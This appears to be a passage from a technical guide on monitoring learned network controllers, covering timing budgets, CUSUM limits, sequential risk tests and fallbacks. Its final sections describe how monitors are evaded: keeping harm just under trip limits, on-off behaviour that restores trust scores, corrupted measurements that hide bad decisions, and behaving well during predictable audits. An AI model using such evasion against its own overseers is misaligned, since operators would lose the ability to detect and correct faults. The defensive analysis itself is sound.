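Total times alone cannot be used to identify why decisions are late, because their distribution depends only on μ − λ. The distribution is the same, with 19% of decisions late, whether the load rises from 100 to 167 requests a second or the load stays at 100 and a fault slows the model from 5 to 7.5 milliseconds. To distinguish the two, the monitor has to record queueing and computation times separately.

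Retraining a healthy model won't shorten a queue. In the example with 180 requests a second, the operator could instead send 80 of them each second, chosen at random, to the fallback, which would reduce the share of the model's decisions that are late to 0.7%. Switching to the fallback completely would also work if the fallback is fast enough, but the network would then run without the model at its busiest time.

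Li and colleagues showed that load can determine whether their router system meets a time budget. Each decision took half a second, and all 300 requests met a ten-second budget when sent one at a time. When about five requests arrived each second, none met it, because the system handled one decision at a time and could complete only two a second. The median request took 234 seconds. The test used a real decision queue, but the times for the later steps came from earlier measurements.

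Long waits can occur well below full load if a few decisions are very slow. This may explain why, when two requests arrived each second in the radio study, 5% of requests to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash waited more than six seconds, although it was using only about 40% of its capacity. Jev was using about 15% of its capacity, and 5% of its requests waited more than 2 milliseconds.

### Missing a deadline and being unable to meet it

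Nokia's claims refer to a model that is "incapable" of deciding in time. A few missed deadlines don't establish that, because another program may have briefly taken over the processor or a burst of requests may have filled the queue.

A fairer test is to send requests one at a time on the hardware the model normally uses. Qwen3.8-Flash answered none of its 300 requests within a second. The true share it can answer in time is therefore very probably below 1%, so it is reasonable to call it incapable of meeting a one-second budget. GLM-5.3-Flash is a less clear case because it met the budget for 24% of requests. An operator could try to find out which requests those were and give the model only requests of that kind.

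A model can pass this test and still fail to keep up with the load. The half-second decision on the router system can meet a ten-second budget at one request a second but not at five. An operator must therefore specify a request rate along with the time budget.

### Allowing a few misses

Real-time engineers call a deadline hard if even one miss counts as a failure. A weakly-hard constraint allows at most m misses in any K consecutive decisions.

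If m is 2 and K is 10, a controller can miss at most two deadlines in any 10 consecutive decisions, so it never misses more than two in a row. A rate controller that decides every 10 milliseconds then never goes more than about 30 milliseconds without a timely decision. If the limit were instead an average of 20% late decisions over an hour, the controller could miss every deadline for 12 minutes.

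The right values depend on what the network can withstand. Suppose the earlier sender's link again drops from 100 megabits per second to 20, but this time just after the rate controller has made a decision. The queue grows by 0.8 megabits before the next decision is due, and by another 0.8 for each decision missed. If the queue can hold 2.5 megabits, it can absorb two misses in a row but not three. K must be large enough for the queue to drain before more misses occur.

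The constraint applies to any K consecutive decisions, so the monitor needs a sliding window. If it checked separate batches of ten, four misses in a row could be split across two batches without exceeding the limit in either.

A weakly-hard constraint counts late decisions, so it has the same drawbacks as other counts. If 1% of a healthy controller's decisions are late at random, it will break the two-in-ten constraint about every five minutes at 100 decisions a second. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because a slow decision delays the requests queued behind it. But if the engineer has derived m and K from what the network can withstand, breaking the constraint is dangerous, and there is good reason for the monitor to act even if the model is healthy and the load caused the misses.

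### What to do when the time runs out

When a decision misses its deadline, the controller can discard it and change nothing, reuse the last action, or apply a default. As with actions that a filter blocks, changing nothing is usually fine for rerouting, but a waiting client needs a default answer. This can be a refusal, which protects the link, or a small temporary grant, which keeps the client connected. Reusing the last sending rate is reasonable for one or two misses, but not for long, because the link's capacity may have fallen.

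Dropping expired requests before the model starts on them leaves more time for the requests behind them. Discarding late answers does not, because the model has already spent the time computing them. In the M/M/1 example with 180 requests a second, more than a third of the model's answers arrive too late to use.

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), a framework for learned programs that manage servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, includes a time limit and a default. The programs have lower priority than customers' work, so a busy server can delay them unpredictably. A prediction may then arrive after the conditions it describes have changed.

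SOL runs two separate loops so that it can keep acting even when the server is too busy to run the model. The first loop collects data, updates the model, and makes predictions, each with an expiry time. The second acts on a prediction as soon as it arrives, or takes a safe default action if no unexpired prediction arrives within a set maximum wait.

The maximum wait for a prediction depends on how much harm a delay does. One program raises processor speed when it predicts that customers' software will benefit. It normally decides every second, but it waits up to five seconds for a prediction before returning the processors to their normal speed. It can wait that long because a few seconds of wasted power do little harm. Another program lends out idle processor cores and has to return them as soon as their owners need them. It predicts demand for the next 25 milliseconds and waits at most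 100 milliseconds for a prediction.

SOL can also substitute a cautious prediction from a simple rule when the model is inaccurate or lacks data. These predictions also expire, because they depend on recent measurements. In one failure test of the processor-speed program, SOL's safeguards limited the increase in power use to 18%, compared with 268% without them.

Saxena and colleagues later criticised SOL for tying its checks to individual learned programs. This makes it hard to enforce a limit that several programs affect together, such as the total delay in reaching memory. They also objected that developers have to write much of the checking code themselves. Their Guardrails can compare a model's overhead with its benefit, which a time budget does not do. For example, a model that takes 5 milliseconds to run and saves only 3 is not worth running, even if it always meets a 10-millisecond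 budget.

### On time but out of date

A decision made within its deadline can still be based on conditions that no longer hold. Belter and Głąbowski give the example of an energy-saving controller that decides to switch off a radio carrier (a band of frequencies that a base station uses) because traffic is low. Before the command takes effect, another controller predicts a surge in demand, so switching off the carrier is no longer the right decision.

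Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to each decision a record of the conditions it depends on, and rechecking those conditions just before carrying it out. If they have changed, the system can modify, delay or reject the action. In their example, it lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. If two actions conflict and there is no time to work out a compromise, the system rejects the one with lower priority. They say that experiments have yet to establish how much delay the extra checks would add.

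Decisions can become stale within a single controller too. Suppose a link has 100 megabits per second free, and two clients each ask for 80. If the model uses the same measurement for both requests, it may grant both in 5 milliseconds and overbook the link by 60 megabits per second. Checking the free capacity again before carrying out the second grant would prevent this.

A time budget that starts when a request arrives does not limit how old the measurements can be. If switches report their load every 30 seconds, a decision that takes 5 milliseconds may rely on data almost 30 seconds old. The monitor therefore needs a separate limit on the age of the measurements.

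Newer measurements help only if the model uses them properly. Li and colleagues tested Jev on deciding where to place an application. When the observations conflicted, it chose the correct action in 50 of 120 cases. When newer evidence had resolved an older conflict, it was correct in only 11 of 120. They recommend that the controller identify which observations are current before passing them to the model.

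A controller may also act again before it can observe the effect of its previous action. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, an arbiter settles conflicts between agents. Because the whole loop takes about seven seconds, the arbiter waits at least eight seconds between switches.

### The monitor's own running time

Any check that runs before a decision takes effect uses part of that decision's time budget. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) timed three ways of deciding when a safer controller should take over a simulated vehicle or aircraft. The first simulates what will happen if the untrusted controller stays in charge. The second, reachability analysis, calculates the range of states that could follow, allowing for uncertainty about the current state. The third uses a neural network trained to decide when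 to switch. The table shows the average time per decision on an ordinary quad-core processor.

| Scenario | Simulation | Reachability | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another in a straight line | 0.9–1.0 ms | 4.9–11.0 ms | 3.6–3.9 ms |
| Vehicle that can steer | 6.8–7.2 ms | 38–40 ms | 3.3–3.6 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding obstacles | 361–375 ms | 178–193 ms | 3.3–3.8 ms |
| Group of four following aircraft | not reported | 876 ms | 6.2 ms |

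These times come from systems other than network controllers, but they suggest how long a thorough check can take. An 876-millisecond check would use most of even a one-second O-RAN loop. The neural network would use between a third and two thirds of a 10-millisecond loop. These times are averages, so some individual checks may have taken much longer.

The neural network was also the only method that avoided a collision in every scenario in the table. Simulation failed in two of the three variations of the straight-line scenario, and reachability analysis failed in one. But using a neural network as the monitor brings back the original problem, because engineers can't tell why it makes its decisions either. The novelty detector and ensembles that Rotman and colleagues tested needed only 0.5 to 4 milliseconds, but they checked for signs of trouble rather than predicting what would happen next.

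Belter and Głąbowski suggest running only quick checks before an action and leaving deeper analysis until afterwards, when its results can inform later decisions. They also suggest checking for conflicts only between controllers that share resources. Checking every pair would take up to 45 comparisons for ten controllers and 4,950 for a hundred.

The operator also has to decide what happens if a check is late. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, bases this decision on the risk of the action being checked. If a safety check exceeds its time budget, the system blocks high-risk actions and refers them for review. It may allow lower-risk ones, but must log and escalate them. Repeated timeouts trigger a circuit breaker that puts the whole system into a restricted mode. An admission controller could similarly allow small grants without a completed check but hold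 back any grant large enough to overload the link.

### Fast and wrong

A wrong decision that arrives quickly passes the time check. In the radio study with 57 cells, Jev returned 99.7% of its answers within a second. But in the 150 cases where the right answer depended on the measurements, it chose the wrong target 14 times.

Faster decisions can even indicate a problem. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compares five increasingly strict sets of rules for AI agents that use software tools. The 95th-percentile delay fell from 14.65 milliseconds under the loosest set to 7.04 under the strictest, because stricter rules rejected requests earlier and limited retries after failures. The last tightening also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed.

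A broken admission controller that immediately refuses every request would still meet its time budget. A monitor could catch some faults of this kind by also setting a lower limit on computation time. If a model that normally takes 5 milliseconds starts answering in 0.1 milliseconds, it has probably stopped doing the calculation.

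## Choosing the limits

A tighter limit causes more false trips but leaves a faulty controller in charge for less time. If an operator can express both kinds of harm in the same unit, it can calculate the best limit h for a CUSUM, the running sum of evidence described earlier.

### Deriving the limit from costs

Factories have long set their quality checks this way. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces the idea to a cost model that Duncan published in 1956, and credits Taylor with first applying it to CUSUM in 1968. For a network controller, the calculation needs five quantities:

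- F, the cost of a false trip;
- C, the extra cost per second of having a faulty controller in charge instead of the fallback;
- v, the average number of faults per second;
- r, the number of decisions per second;
- D, the amount by which the sum rises per decision, on average, during a fault.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the two results that connect these quantities to h. The average number of decisions between false trips grows in proportion to eʰ, and a fault takes about h/D decisions to detect. If the first number is taken to be exactly eʰ, there are r/eʰ false trips per second, and each fault lasts h/(Dr) seconds before the monitor trips. The total cost per second is then

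K(h) = F r e⁻ʰ + C v h / (D r).

Raising h shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at F r e⁻ʰ = C v / (D r), which gives

eʰ = F D r² / (C v).

The admission controller in the running example makes 100 decisions a second, and D is 0.041 for a fault that raises the flagged share from 1% to 5%. Suppose a false trip costs $50, a faulty controller costs $20 a second more than the fallback, and a fault occurs every ten days on average. Then eʰ is about 890 million, so the best limit h is 20.6. With this limit, the monitor takes five seconds to detect a fault and makes a false trip about every 103 days. Detection delays cost about $3,640 a year and false trips about $180. At the best limit, delays always cost h times as much as false trips, so an operator who loses equal amounts to both has set the limit too low.

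These costs are hard to estimate, but large errors in them do little harm. If the true cost of a false trip is ten times the estimate, the best h rises by ln 10, or 2.3, which adds about half a second to the delay. A tenfold error in C or v moves h by the same amount. In the example, setting the limit 2.3 too high raises the yearly cost from $3,820 to $4,070, while setting it 2.3 too low raises the cost to $5,000, so an operator in doubt should choose the higher limit.

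The formula already errs on the high side when setting the limit. False trips in this example are about 70 times rarer than eʰ implies, so the best limit is closer to 16.4, which would save about a second per fault.

A more sophisticated rule than CUSUM would gain little under these assumptions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that when false alarms must be very rare, no method has a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

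The assumption that harm grows at a constant rate with delay matters more. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) states that if harm grows exponentially, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. Harm in a network can accelerate, even if not exponentially. If a faulty admission controller adds 5 megabits per second of overload every second, and clients suffer in proportion to the overload, a ten-second delay does four times as much harm as a five-second one. In such cases, the operator should set a lower limit than the formula gives.

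### Errors in the healthy rate

A much smaller error in the healthy rate can make the monitor useless. The table shows how a CUSUM with a limit of 13.8, designed for a healthy rate of 1%, behaves when the true rate is higher, assuming independent flags.

| True healthy rate | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days |
| 1.2% | 21 hours |
| 1.5% | 80 minutes |
| 2% | 3 minutes |
| 2.5% | 31 seconds |

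The last row is easy to check. With the weights given earlier and 2.5% of decisions flagged, the average change in the sum is 0.025 × 1.609 − 0.975 × 0.041, which is almost zero, so the sum no longer tends to fall back. The variance of each step is about 0.066, and a sum with no trend takes about h²/0.066 decisions to wander from zero up to h. For a limit of 13.8, that is 2,900 decisions, or 29 seconds. The flag that causes the trip usually carries the sum a little past the limit, which accounts for the other two seconds.

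Raising the limit h barely helps, because the time between false trips now grows with the square of h instead of exponentially. Even the limit of 20.6 from the cost calculation would cause a false trip about every 67 seconds.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested this kind of error on yes-or-no data. For every combination of rates tested, a CUSUM designed with healthy and faulty rates that were both 10 percentage points too high did substantially worse than a method that does not need the healthy rate in advance.

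### How much data the healthy rate needs

An engineer who sees no flags in 300 decisions can conclude only that the healthy flag rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no flags, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Estimating a rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

decisions. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, n is about 9,500. If flags come in clusters, as in the earlier example, the engineer needs about three times as many. The admission controller makes that many decisions in five minutes. A controller that decides once a minute needs almost a week to make even 9,500.

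The estimate is still rough because those 9,500 decisions contain only about 95 flags. According to the table, false trips are about nine times as frequent at a true rate of 1.2%, the edge of the margin, as at 1%.

*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for disease surveillance, where health agencies count cases in each period. Setting the limit from an estimated healthy rate as if the estimate were exact gave a 40% to 60% chance that false alarms would be more frequent than intended. Even with 1,000 periods of data averaging 0.1 cases each, the standard deviation of the time between false alarms was still 44% of its average.

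Their remedy is to choose a limit high enough that the intended interval holds with high probability, whatever the true rate. This slows detection, but using knowledge of the disease can recover some of the speed. On records of chikungunya infections in returning travellers, a version that used such knowledge found nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

### Why the healthy rate moves

Five minutes of data also can't show how the healthy flag rate changes over a day. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of requests from business customers and 3% of requests from home users when the model is working normally. During the day, 80% of requests come from businesses, so the overall healthy rate is 1%. In the evening, 80% come from home users, and the rate is 2.5%. A CUSUM calibrated at noon will then trip about twice a minute all evening.

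If the monitor counts late decisions too, its healthy rate also rises with load.

One solution is to give each situation its own healthy rate. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* compared a standard CUSUM with one that adjusts for changes in the expected number of cases. Both were meant to average 400 observations between false alarms. In three simulated situations, the standard version averaged between about 270 and 440, while the adjusted one stayed close to 400. A trust monitor could similarly set its weights by request type and current load, but the engineer would then have to estimate many healthy rates, each from less data.

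Another solution is to accept a range of healthy rates. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats a whole set of models as normal and limits the chance of a false alarm for all of them. A simple version for the admission controller is a CUSUM designed for a healthy rate of 2.5%, the highest in the range. It will make few false trips at any time of day. But the evidence per decision for a 5% fault falls from 0.041 to 0.010, so with a limit of 13.8 the detection delay grows from just over 3 seconds to 14. The CUSUM will also miss a fault that raises the flagged share from 1% to 2.5% at noon.

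A model update can suddenly change the healthy rate. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out, for language-model services, that a threshold calibrated for one model gives no guarantee for its replacement. It proposes a test that covers the whole deployment and reserves part of the allowed false-alarm probability for errors in calibrating each new version. A network operator can also run the updated model in shadow mode to estimate its healthy rate before putting it in control.

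### Judgement and held-out data

The simplest way to set a limit is to ask someone who knows the network. The 5% limit on false submits in Guardrails and the 0.5 limit on Yao and Yan's trust score are both round numbers of this kind. Judgement needs no data, so a limit can be set on the day a model is deployed. It works best when the limit has a physical meaning, such as the number of bad grants the fallback can still correct, and works badly for a score with no natural units. People are also poor at guessing how often a rule will be triggered by chance.

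The engineer can calibrate the limit, rather than guess it, on data from normal operation that were kept out of training. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes a procedure for hospitals that also suits a controller. The engineer simulates many healthy sequences of a chosen length, runs the CUSUM on each without a limit, and records its highest value. For a 1% chance of a false trip over that length, the engineer sets the limit at the value that only 1% of these recorded values exceed.

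Flags come in clusters in real traffic, and a simulation that generates them independently will miss this. Replaying recorded traffic in its original order preserves the clusters, but testing for rare false trips takes a long recording. Three months without a false trip shows only, at 95% confidence, that false trips are at least a month apart on average. The recording must also be free of faults, because a limit set from it would treat any fault it contains as normal. Rotman and colleagues calibrated their monitors but did not establish how often they would trip outside training conditions.

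Calibration can also be based on something other than what the monitor is meant to detect. *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) compares a sliding window of recent inputs with a reference set from the training data. Each input gets a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and a standard statistical test checks whether the scores in the window differ from those in the reference set. The window holds 25 inputs for images and 50 for sound or brain recordings. The method detected changes in the data with less than 20% error on over 90% of the test streams.

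The test uses a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm in a single check. A controller that made 100 decisions a second would fill four separate windows of 25 every second, so the test would raise a false alarm about once every five seconds. A monitor that checks all day needs either a much stricter significance level or a test designed for repeated checks.

### Confidence bounds

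Some monitors estimate the probability of trouble and how uncertain that estimate is. They can then trip when trouble is merely possible or wait until it is nearly certain.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. Such an agent often computes a Q-value for each available action, an estimate of the total reward that the action will lead to. SMARLA treats states with similar Q-values as the same and records which groups of states the agent has visited so far. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees trained on earlier safe and unsafe runs, then estimates the probability that the current run will end in a safety violation. The confidence interval is

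average estimate ± 1.96 σ/√m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. The monitor can raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval, the average or the lower end reaches a threshold.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested these options with a 50% threshold on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. The table gives the average step at which the alarm came and the number of false alarms.

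| Task | Upper end | Average | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Step 41, 11 false | Step 49, 2 false | Step 57, none false |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | Step 21, 2 false | Step 33, 1 false | Step 44, 1 false |
| Driving on a highway | Step 4.0, 46 false | Step 4.2, 40 false | Step 3.6, 38 false |

In the first two tasks, using the upper end of the interval gave much earlier warnings and caught every violation, but it raised a few false alarms. SMARLA did worse on the highway task, where it predicted only 40 of the 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, more than half of all its alarms. Choosing a different end of the interval made little difference there.

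They also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%. The lower threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones, and the higher one had the opposite effect. They found 50% a good compromise for all three tasks, but recommend testing several values for each new agent.

The interval measures only how much the trees disagree, and all the trees were trained on the same runs. Quadrupling the number of trees halves the interval's width without adding any information about the agent. If the training runs lack some kind of failure, the interval can be narrow and wrong, as with the ensembles discussed earlier.

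SMARLA also assumes that the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, always makes the same choice in the same state, and computes Q-values. A controller that sets a continuous sending rate doesn't fit these assumptions without changes. A network controller also runs indefinitely, so the operator would have to divide its work into periods and label past ones as safe or unsafe.

### Tests that allow constant checking

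An ordinary statistical test is valid only if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that repeats the test after every decision has many chances to raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a test designed to raise a false alarm 10% of the time. When they ran the test continuously, the share of simulations with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

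Their own test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level δ, however often the monitor checks. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, it uses held-out data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate.
2. After each new result, it calculates a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. The bound is wide enough to hold at all times at once.
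3. It raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε, where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

Because U allows for uncertainty in the normal error rate, a small held-out sample delays detection but does not cause extra false trips. In one simulation, a sample of 1,000 left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. The test is also designed not to raise an alarm for harmless changes. A network trained to read handwritten digits still worked under several distortions but failed when the digits were shifted sideways or up and down, although people find that change the easiest to ignore. The test consistently raised an alarm only for the shifted digits.

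The guarantee requires independent results, a limit on how bad a single error can be, and the true outcome of at least some decisions. The last requirement is the hardest for a network controller to meet, since nobody learns how a refused request would have turned out. The monitor could run the test on flags instead, but the guarantee would then cover the share of decisions flagged, not how many are bad.

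The test can also be slow, because L concerns the average since deployment. Suppose the flagged share is 1% for a day and then jumps to 5%, and the operator tolerates an increase of one percentage point. The average takes eight hours after the jump to pass 2%, and the test can't trip reliably before then. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every decision and raises an alarm when any of them trips. The average time between false alarms is then at least 1/δ decisions. But this gives up the original guarantee, since a false alarm will eventually occur, as with CUSUM.

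A later paper, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), loosens some of these requirements and treats the test as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each bet is that the error rate is above the limit, at odds that give no advantage if the rate is acceptable. If the rate stays acceptable, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Once a fault begins, good bets make the stake grow quickly.

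*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method for monitoring models that keep updating themselves. The method uses the model's own uncertainty in place of true outcomes, so it works only if that uncertainty remains informative after conditions change. In an experiment reported in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the method never raised an alarm as images became noisier.

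Zhang and colleagues' monitor estimates the error rate from many automatic guesses, then corrects the estimate using the few examples that have both a guess and a true label. At each step, it received one example with a true label and 15 without. In the image experiment, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a test that used only the true labels. In the language model experiment, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the other test at about step 530.

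Those delays are long, especially since the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Better guesses shorten them somewhat. When the strongest model supplied the guesses instead of the weakest, the language-model alarm came at step 450 rather than step 509.

Another test used a radio receiver with a learned decoder. Phones regularly send pilot symbols that the receiver already knows, so it has some true outcomes to check the decoder against. The combined method again raised the alarm earlier on average than using the pilots alone. An admission controller has no known answers like these, but the small random sample suggested earlier for traffic filters would serve the same purpose.

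*Who Drifted* (2026) compared a betting test with two older methods on streams of scores from an automated judge of language-model answers. A rolling test, a type common in industry, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A calibrated method related to CUSUM reduced false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight increase in the judge's leniency only 8% and 40% of the time. The betting test had a false-alarm rate of 3%, detected between 83% and 100% of the changes, and needed no calibration data.

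Updating a trust monitor's rules or its novelty detector can change the share of decisions it flags, even if the model has not changed. An operator can check for this by running the monitor on the same set of old decisions every day.

### When some decisions do more harm than others

A count treats all flagged decisions alike, but granting 500 megabits per second too much is far worse than granting 0.5 too much. The monitor can instead weight each flagged decision by its estimated harm. In the earlier example, the fallback could relieve an overload of 100 megabits per second, so the monitor could add up the excess bandwidth in the flagged grants still in force and trip before the total reaches 100.

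Weights make the healthy level harder to estimate. Suppose one flag in 100 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The heavy flags then make up about half of the total weight. The admission controller produces a flag every second in normal operation, so it takes nearly three hours to collect 100 heavy ones. A single incorrect heavy flag can also cause a false trip.

Sequential tests have a related problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas have to assume a maximum harm per decision, because without one no amount of data can rule out a rare, enormous error. If the maximum is 500 megabits, an ordinary error of half a megabit is only a thousandth of it, and the test becomes slow to detect many small errors. It is usually better to catch serious single errors with a filter and the rest with the count.

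In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues design monitors that estimate the probability that the conditions for a safety guarantee still hold. One of their measures for grading monitors counts only overconfidence, because they consider false alarms safe and missed alarms unsafe. A monitor that reports 90% when the true probability is 80% has an error of 10 points, while one that reports 80% when the true probability is 90% has none.

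### When the fallback is worse

That reasoning holds for a vehicle that can stop, but a network has to keep carrying traffic, and its fallback may do worse than a slightly faulty model. Suppose a learned controller normally gets 2% of its decisions wrong and the fallback gets 6% wrong. If a fault raises the model's error rate to 5%, the monitor may correctly detect a change, but switching would raise the error rate further, to 6%. C is then negative in the cost formula, and no limit is high enough.

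The monitor should therefore look for faults that make the model worse than the fallback, and report smaller ones to an engineer. The earlier test, which flags 90% of bad decisions and 1% of good ones, would flag about 2.8% of all decisions when the model is healthy and 6.3% when its error rate is 6%. An engineer could design the CUSUM to detect a fault that raises the flagged share to 12%. The sum would then tend to rise only when more than about 6.4% of decisions are flagged, which is roughly where the fallback becomes the better choice.

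That point also changes with traffic, because a simple rule may work well at night and badly during a surge, which is when the model is most likely to be flagged. If the fallback runs in the background, the monitor can check the fallback's proposed decisions too and switch only if they look better than the model's. This comparison is fair only if the test detects the fallback's typical mistakes, such as refusing too many requests.

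### Fixed and adaptive limits

A fixed limit, such as 50 flagged decisions in the last 1,000, is easy to explain to a customer or a regulator. Anyone with the log, including an investigator after an outage, can count the flags and check whether the monitor should have tripped. Engineers can test the limit before deployment and know it will be the same a year later.

A fixed limit has to cover every hour and every kind of traffic. If it is high enough to avoid false trips in the evening, it will miss moderate faults at noon. An adaptive limit can stay just above a healthy controller's rate of bad decisions as that rate changes through the day.

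But an adaptive limit can also rise with a slow fault and so miss it. Suppose the monitor trips when the share of flagged decisions reaches twice the previous day's figure, and a fault increases that share by a tenth of its value each day. The share never doubles overnight, so the monitor never trips. Starting from 1%, the share reaches 17% after 30 days. A fixed limit of 5% would have tripped the monitor on day 17.

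Some limits vary without depending on recent data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* varies the required evidence during an episode, using a formula chosen beforehand. An operator could likewise publish a table of limits for each hour and type of traffic, based on data from a period that engineers have checked for faults. An auditor can verify such a table almost as easily as a single number, and a slow fault can't alter it.

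The table still has to be updated as the network changes. If an engineer must approve each new version, someone will at least see a gradual rise in the healthy rate. The operator can also keep a fixed ceiling that no update may exceed, set at the point where the fallback would do better or could no longer repair the damage.

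## What deliberate manipulation does to the two checks

The limits discussed so far suit accidental faults. A botched update produces bad decisions at a rate unrelated to the limit, but someone who wants to harm the network or take more than a fair share of it can adapt to the limit. That person does not need to control the model, because clients choose what traffic to send, phones report the radio conditions that some controllers rely on, and programs from outside suppliers may run alongside the controller.

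### Harm kept below the limit

A monitor that trips at five flags in a batch of 100 decisions lets four through in every batch. At 100 decisions a second, that is 345,600 flagged decisions a day without a trip. The limit caps the flagged harm in each batch, but the total keeps growing as long as the controller runs. Bad decisions that the monitor fails to flag don't count towards the limit.

If each of the four grants is 5 megabits per second too large, one batch adds at most 20 megabits per second of overload. But if grants last ten minutes on average, about 2,400 bad ones will eventually be in force at once. A separate limit on the total excess in force, as suggested earlier for weighted flags, would trip after five seconds if set at 100 megabits per second.

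An attacker who can't see the flag count would struggle to use the whole allowance. The healthy controller already produces about one flag per batch. If the attacker adds three more to every batch, the total reaches five or more in a quarter of batches, and the monitor trips after about four seconds on average. Seeing the current count would let the attacker stop at four each time, so the operator should keep the count secret.

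Limiting the total number of flags per day helps against slow harm. The healthy controller produces about 86,400 flags a day, and chance alone moves that figure by only a few hundred. A second limit of 90,000 a day would therefore leave room for about 3,600 extra flags, compared with 259,200 extra under the batch limit alone. But the healthy rate also drifts. At 1.2%, a healthy controller produces 103,680 flags a day, so a more realistic limit is 105,000, which leaves room for 18,600 extra flags when the rate is 1%. The daily limit is also slow to take effect, because someone using the full batch allowance would take more than seven hours to reach it.

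The operator can look for harm that the monitor doesn't flag by auditing randomly chosen decisions against data the monitor doesn't normally use. Auditing one decision in 1,000 means 8,640 audits a day, so most of them have to be automatic. If 0.1% of all decisions are bad and unflagged, the audits will include about nine of them a day. If there are only 100 such decisions a day, the chance of auditing at least one that day is about 10%. The choice has to be random because a person who can predict the audits can behave well during them.

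### Good behaviour between bad spells

A window has to discard old decisions to react to new ones, which helps anyone who alternates between good and bad behaviour. Researchers have studied this problem for years in wireless sensor networks, where small devices pass on each other's messages. An attacker who captures a device can make it drop messages, and encryption does not prevent this because the device holds valid keys. Its neighbours therefore listen to check whether it forwards what it receives, and give it a trust score.

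In an on-off attack, the captured device drops messages for a while, lets its score recover, and starts again. *A Secure Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that the device can recover its score by waiting as well as by behaving well. A trust monitor can prevent recovery by waiting if it raises a score only when it observes good decisions.

In *A Robust Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Ishmanov, Kim and Nam (2015) simulated three on-off patterns with about the same total misbehaviour, spread over 60%, 40% or 20% of periods. Existing scoring methods did worst on the 60% pattern, in which misbehaviour was frequent but mild. Their method also counts the share of recent periods in which a device misbehaved. For example, a device that drops 20% of messages in every period scores 0.8 if only its worst recent rate counts, well above the trust threshold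 of 0.6. The new method gives 70% of the weight to how often the device misbehaved, which lowers the score to 0.24.

The new method detected all three patterns more evenly than the others, but the comparison favoured it because it used the previous ten periods in the on-off tests, while the others used three. It also raised more false alarms, including two in 100 evaluations of a well-behaved device.

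Another approach is to make trust fall quickly and rise slowly. *Securing Software-Defined WSNs Communication via Trust Management* (Bin-Yahya, Alhussein and Shen, 2021) moves a score halfway towards the latest result when that result is worse, but only 30% of the way when it is better. A device with a score of zero then needs four perfect periods to pass the 0.7 required for trust, instead of the two it would need if the score also rose halfway each time. In the paper's simulations, a device that alternated between dropping all messages and behaving well was rated untrusted for more than 70% of the attack, but one that steadily dropped 10% of messages was never rated worse than "uncertain".

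Their method also heavily penalizes busy devices, because it divides each score by the square root of one plus the number of failures. A device that forwards 990 of 1,000 messages scores 0.298, just inside the untrusted range, whereas its beta reputation score would be 0.989. The admission controller in the running example has 1% of its decisions flagged when healthy, so it would fail such a test every ten seconds.

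On-off behaviour is a particular problem for a monitor that returns control automatically. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) describes weaknesses in existing ways of restoring trust and proposes one meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised bad behaviour. A simpler precaution is to take past trips into account, for example by doubling the length of the trial after each trip that day. However, this also delays the return of control longer than necessary when a brief, genuine fault caused the trip.

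### Corrupted measurements

So far the monitor has had accurate information. Suppose that a link with a capacity of 1,000 megabits per second is carrying 950, but someone has changed the reported load to 600. The learned controller grants another 200. If the monitor checks the grant against the same report, it calculates a total of 800, which is within capacity, and doesn't flag the decision. The false report both causes the bad decision and hides it from the monitor, so the count of bad decisions stays at zero and no limit on that count will help.

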